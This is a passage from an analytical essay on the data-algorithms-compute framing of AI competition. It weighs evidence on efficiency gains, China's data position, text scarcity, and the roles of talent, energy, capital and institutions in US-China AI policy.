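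Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale and compared scores with compute. Their result depended heavily on which models they used to work out how much compute helps. Meta's first two Llama families implied gains of four- to fivefold a year, and Llama 3.1 implied 20-fold. The main published estimates of the yearly gain differ in what they cover as well as in size:

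| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | About 3× | Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | About 2.1× | Model design and training methods at 2023 scale, without better data |
| Patel and Han | About 1.6× | Public designs and datasets in small training runs, 2019–2025 |
| Ho and colleagues | About 6× (range 1–50×) | Frontier models on many benchmarks |
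| Epoch AI | About 10× (range 2–50×) | Ho's best guess for all training, including the stages after pretraining |

Ho gives the last range 80 percent confidence and says the guess might change from day to day. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows tenfold, software accounts for 59 percent of the growth in effective compute. At the ends of Ho's range, that share is 30 or 71 percent. The evidence is therefore too uncertain to show whether compute or software has contributed more, and it is even weaker on how to divide the software part between data and algorithms. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list the rate of efficiency gains inside the companies among the biggest unknowns, and ask developers to publish the training compute of models released after 2024.

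### Does China's population give it an advantage?

The claim that China has more data has nevertheless influenced policy a good deal. The investor Kai-Fu Lee wrote in *AI Superpowers* that "data is the new oil, China is the new Saudi Arabia". Ryseff (2020) reported in *The United States Can Only Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies* a belief among Chinese experts that a large population and weak privacy rules gave their country a lasting advantage.

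*Messier than Oil*, a 2020 CSET brief that quotes Lee's line, replied that a country's total stock of raw data matters little, and that the advantage lies in being first to have data stored, cleaned, labeled and ready for training for a specific application. The brief was about military AI, for which consumer records are of little use. It did not deny that consumer data is useful for consumer products, so Lee's claim could still hold for a shopping app.

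The argument that China's large population gives it a data advantage has held up badly for language models. Chinese makes up 1.3 percent of web content and English nearly half, according to The Next Web's *China’s new AI bottleneck isn’t chips* (2026). Much of what Chinese people write is inside WeChat and Douyin, which don't share data with outside developers. Chinese companies can train on English text too, so the 1.3 percent figure overstates their handicap. But text that anyone can download doesn't favor the country with the most people. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People’s Republic of Data* (2026) describes public text as a commodity that gives little competitive advantage.

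The commission thinks the scarce data is now in factory records, private databases and sensor readings, and that China is pursuing it. Chinese governments have published more public datasets than the governments of any other country. The head of the National Data Administration reported more than 500 petabytes of high-quality datasets by September 2025. But private firms have been reluctant to take part, and much of the data is poor. In June 2026 Beijing stopped approving new data-backed securities, partly because the issuers' standards were questionable.

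Chinese officials do not seem to think they already have an advantage in data. A draft policy from April 2026, which CSET translated as *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), treats data as a growing bottleneck, particularly for robots and other systems that deal with the physical world. China may well come to lead in that kind of data. If it does, the size of its manufacturing industry and the state's power to make organizations share data will probably have mattered more than the size of its population.

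### Will AI run out of text?

The other claim is that AI progress will slow because developers are running out of human writing. In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI predicted that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026. In 2024, they estimated that developers would use up all public human text between 2026 and 2032. The US-China commission now says that frontier developers have largely exhausted the open web, so the prediction about supply looks roughly right.

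A limited supply of text need not slow AI progress, because developers can train models to learn more from the same text. Cunningham and colleagues note that a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attributed most efficiency gains to this kind of improvement, which would mean that data won't become a bottleneck. Ho has since called the paper's finding weak evidence, because small changes to the statistical method sometimes reversed it.

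Developers can also make new data. Much of the recent effort has gone into reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks that a program can score, such as repairing software until it passes a set of tests. Developers use computing power to run the model on these tasks, and its attempts become training data, as AlphaZero's games against itself did. Patel and Han say that much of the progress of the past two years came from reinforcement learning, which would explain how models kept improving as the supply of new text dwindled.

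Whether this can continue is less certain. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and they warn that if its benefits are small, progress in pretraining will stall, because filtering a fixed stock of text can bring only limited gains. Automatic scoring works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Much professional work can't be checked this way, and recording enough examples of people doing it could take years or decades. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines that objection among others and concludes that data shortages would slow a period of very rapid AI progress but not stop it.

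## What does the triad leave out?

The triad leaves out the electricity a training run needs, the researchers who plan it, the money to pay them, and the work of putting the finished model to use. A defender can reply that the triad lists technical inputs and that everything else acts through them, since money buys chips, electricity runs them, and researchers write the algorithms.

That reply is a fair description of how companies build AI, but it helps much less with choosing a policy, because governments mostly act on the things that data, algorithms and compute depend on. An official who learns that the country is short of compute still doesn't know whether it needs more chips or more power lines, which involve different laws and departments.

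### Talent

Writers disagree about where talent belongs in the triad. Cronin made it a fourth ingredient, while Buchanan's 2020 report treated it as part of what produces better algorithms. Sastry and colleagues' 2024 paper on compute governance shows it supporting all three inputs, which is probably closest to how an AI laboratory works. Choosing and cleaning training text and keeping thousands of chips working together for weeks both take skill. A government that thinks of visas for skilled workers only as a way to get better algorithms will therefore undervalue them.

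In the summer of 2022, CSET asked AI researchers in the United States what held their work back. It published the results in 2023, and Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) turned them into a conference paper, *Resource Democratization*. The team had listed 27,172 people at US institutions who had published in leading AI journals or conferences, and another 3,894 who worked on AI in industry. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, a response rate of less than 2 percent if everyone on the list was invited. Two-thirds of the people who finished the survey worked at universities and 29 percent in industry.

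Ninety percent of survey respondents said that specialized knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project of the previous five years. Fifty-two percent said the same of large amounts of compute, and 51 percent of unique data. That is weak evidence of a shortage, since few researchers would say that skill hadn't mattered. Their answers about spending are more useful. If their budget doubled, 52 percent would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, while about a fifth would buy compute and a similar share would collect or clean data. Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute.

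Still, 76 percent of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project over the previous two years because they didn't have enough compute, though 43 percent had never rejected one for that reason. Fifty-nine percent strongly agreed that compute had driven the past decade's progress, more than for any other factor, but only 40 percent strongly agreed that it would drive the next decade's. For better algorithms, the share rose from 31 percent for the past decade to 53 percent for the next.

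The respondents gave these answers a few months before ChatGPT came out, and most of them did not build frontier models. Those who used the most compute worried most about getting enough, especially those at universities. Gelles and colleagues accept that a lack of compute was holding back progress toward more general models, but say this affected a small minority of researchers. That minority matters most for chip controls, which are meant to slow a rival's development of frontier models. The survey is therefore better evidence about domestic public spending than about chip controls. CSET concluded from the survey that compute is not an "all-purpose lever", and warned that giving researchers large amounts of compute could widen existing inequalities, since those who already use a lot may be best placed to use more.

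*The AI Grand Bargain* (2025), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Buchanan and a former White House colleague, Tantum Collins, cites a Georgetown study of research from 2010 to 2021, which found that 70 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States came from abroad. Buchanan and Collins warn that the Trump administration's treatment of foreign students and workers, including a $100,000 fee on applications for a common skilled-worker visa, could send many home, some of them to China. The study's figure shows how much American AI depends on immigration, but not whether researchers are scarcer than chips.

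AI systems now do some AI research themselves. In the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan gave the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google system that found a way to do matrix multiplication, the core arithmetic of AI training, 23 percent faster. That figure applied to one component of Google's training code, and Google put the saving on the whole training run at about 1 percent. As such systems improve, companies can increasingly use compute to do research. A country with many chips and few researchers could then make up for some of its shortage of researchers, which would strengthen the case for putting compute first and make the 2022 answers a poorer guide. People would still be needed at first. Buchanan expects the same kind of automation in cyber operations, and he thought very skilled people would still have to manage it there.

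### Energy

Energy is a condition for having usable compute at all, since a chip in a warehouse performs no calculations. If a company owns N chips, has P watts of power, and needs w watts to run each chip and its share of the cooling, the number it can run is

min(N, P / w)

A company with a million chips that need 1.4 kilowatts each can run only about 714,000 of them on a 1-gigawatt supply. Buying more of the same chips adds no usable compute until the company finds more power.

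In its November 2026 outlook, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, double the current level (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). The IEA also counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*).

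Developers can often build a data center much faster than a utility can extend the grid to it, as the UN's Economic Commission for Europe warned in Global Issues' *AI datacentres pose growing threat to electricity systems worldwide* (2026). Projects totaling more than 2,500 gigawatts are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. That total includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centers, so it is a better measure of connection delays than of AI's power shortage.

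Buchanan and Collins think the United States is badly placed to power AI. It added almost no net generating capacity between 2005 and 2020, and they cite an estimate by Anthropic, a company that Buchanan advises, that AI alone will need 50 gigawatts of new power there by 2028. China produces more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has installed over 90 gigawatts of clean capacity in some single months. Their comparison of the 90 gigawatts with the 50 overstates China's advantage, because most of the capacity added in those record months was solar. Solar panels in China average perhaps 15 percent of their rated output over a year, so 90 gigawatts of them would supply about 14 gigawatts on average. China still has a large lead in building power plants, and Chinese companies can make do with less efficient chips because they have the electricity to run more of them.

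But the American shortage may be less serious than it sounds, because electricity is a small part of what AI costs. Doubling data centers' consumption would take roughly 500 more terawatt-hours a year, which would cost $50 billion at $100 per megawatt-hour, a fairly high price. The IEA expects investment in data centers to total about $4 trillion by 2030, or some $800 billion a year. Companies spending on that scale can pay well above the usual price to get power sooner.

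Many are already doing so. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) describes developers in the United States and Europe planning their own gas-fired plants because the grid is slow to connect them. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants could be supplying data centers worldwide by 2030, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. That would be enough for a third to a half of the 93 large sites. But gas turbines are also in short supply, after orders for data centers rose 70 percent in 2025. The IEA also thinks that better equipment and more flexible rules could let existing grids connect up to 1,600 of the 2,500 gigawatts in the near term.

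So the power constraint looks more like a delay than a fixed limit, and it isn't the only constraint. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists memory chips and advanced packaging, the assembly of chips into a finished processor, as bottlenecks alongside turbines and transmission lines. Despite the boom in spending, the report's central projection for 2030 had barely changed from the year before.

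Delay could still change where companies build. Buchanan and Collins worry that American firms will move important facilities to places with spare power, such as the Gulf, where a host government unhappy with Washington could switch them off. BloombergNEF's examples of remedies for delay include making developers commit money to keep their place in the queue, and connecting them sooner if they accept interruptions to their supply. A government could subsidize chip factories for years as compute policy without changing any of these rules.

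### Capital

Money pays for chips, licensed data and salaries, so it would be odd to list it as a fourth input. Technology companies spent more than $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to w.media's *Data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026), and the IEA thought the total could rise another 75 percent in 2026, to about $700 billion. Five companies now spend more on capital projects, mostly data centers, than the world invests in producing oil and gas.

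Buchanan and Collins see this as good news for taxpayers, because private investors are paying for work on a scale that once required a government. Private spending on that scale also means that a grant of a few billion dollars would hardly change what the largest American companies can build, though it could matter a great deal to universities or the low-income countries that Velasco and colleagues wrote about.

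Applying the triad would mean giving such recipients chips, data or training, but the researchers in CSET's survey mostly preferred cash. When Gelles and colleagues asked which government resources would be useful, 325 people chose grant funding, 268 chose compute, 238 data and 148 technical staff. One respondent said that "government is generally bad at predicting what resources will be needed". Researchers have an interest in money with few conditions, but the argument is reasonable. If nobody knows in advance which input a project will run short of, its leader is more likely to find out than an official.

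Capital also depends on demand for AI once it has been built. Investors pay for data centers because they expect customers, and Buchanan and Collins attribute the surge in investment to rapidly growing revenue. If customers stopped buying, companies would order fewer chips even if they had plenty of power and researchers. The triad covers the inputs used to produce AI but leaves out the revenue from its use, which helps pay for those inputs.

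### Institutions

Institutions supply some of the inputs, such as when a government opens its medical records or a regulator approves a power line. They also decide whether anyone benefits from a finished model. The best data, algorithms and compute won't by themselves get a model onto an army's classified networks, so the claim that everything else acts through the three inputs fails here.

Buchanan's three-part view of the competition with China allows for the possibility that the United States builds the best models and still falls behind. He told ChinaTalk that this could happen if the country failed to adopt them in national security, as Britain and France did with the tank.

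The comparison is stronger than Buchanan made it, because France and Britain together had more tanks than Germany in 1940 and lost through poor organization and tactics. But Germany's advantage didn't last, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on to build far more tanks than Germany. A country with a large lead in compute might also have time to learn from a rival that uses AI better, if the contest is long enough.

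Buchanan used "adoption" to mean things like how soon an intelligence agency can use a company's new model on secret material after its release, and how far the agency will redesign its work to suit the model. He wanted an equivalent of Hyman Rickover, the admiral who brought nuclear power into the US Navy. He acknowledged that he had never worked in the Defense Department or an intelligence agency and did not know how to do the job himself. He also worried that the agencies were losing some of the people who understood AI best.

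The essay with Collins turns these concerns into a proposal. The government would help companies get energy, foreign talent and protection from spies. In return, companies would help officials understand AI and build it into national security work. The proposal is modeled on the American railroads of the nineteenth century. Private companies mostly planned and built them, while the government organized permits and set standards for things like track widths and brakes. In the summer of 2020, Buchanan had asked how the government could invest in research and keep chips from a rival, but by 2025 he was asking what help companies needed from the government and what officials needed to learn from them.

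Protection from spies is especially hard to fit into the triad. A rival that steals a model's weights gets the result of all three inputs without paying for the training, although it still needs chips to run the model. Buchanan and Collins think Chinese spies will also look for the methods companies use to get more out of their compute, which are particularly valuable to a country short of chips. They want the government to share intelligence about hacking and help companies vet foreign recruits. They don't discuss how that vetting would fit with their call to welcome more scientists from abroad, though if done badly it could drive away the people they most want to attract.

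Both authors served under President Biden, and in the essay they credit his administration with most of the progress and blame its successor for most of the setbacks. Their case for power lines and visas doesn't depend on that history. They still consider compute important, and describe China's inability to make advanced chips in large quantities as its "one devastating disadvantage". They mention training data once, as a possible source of discrimination.
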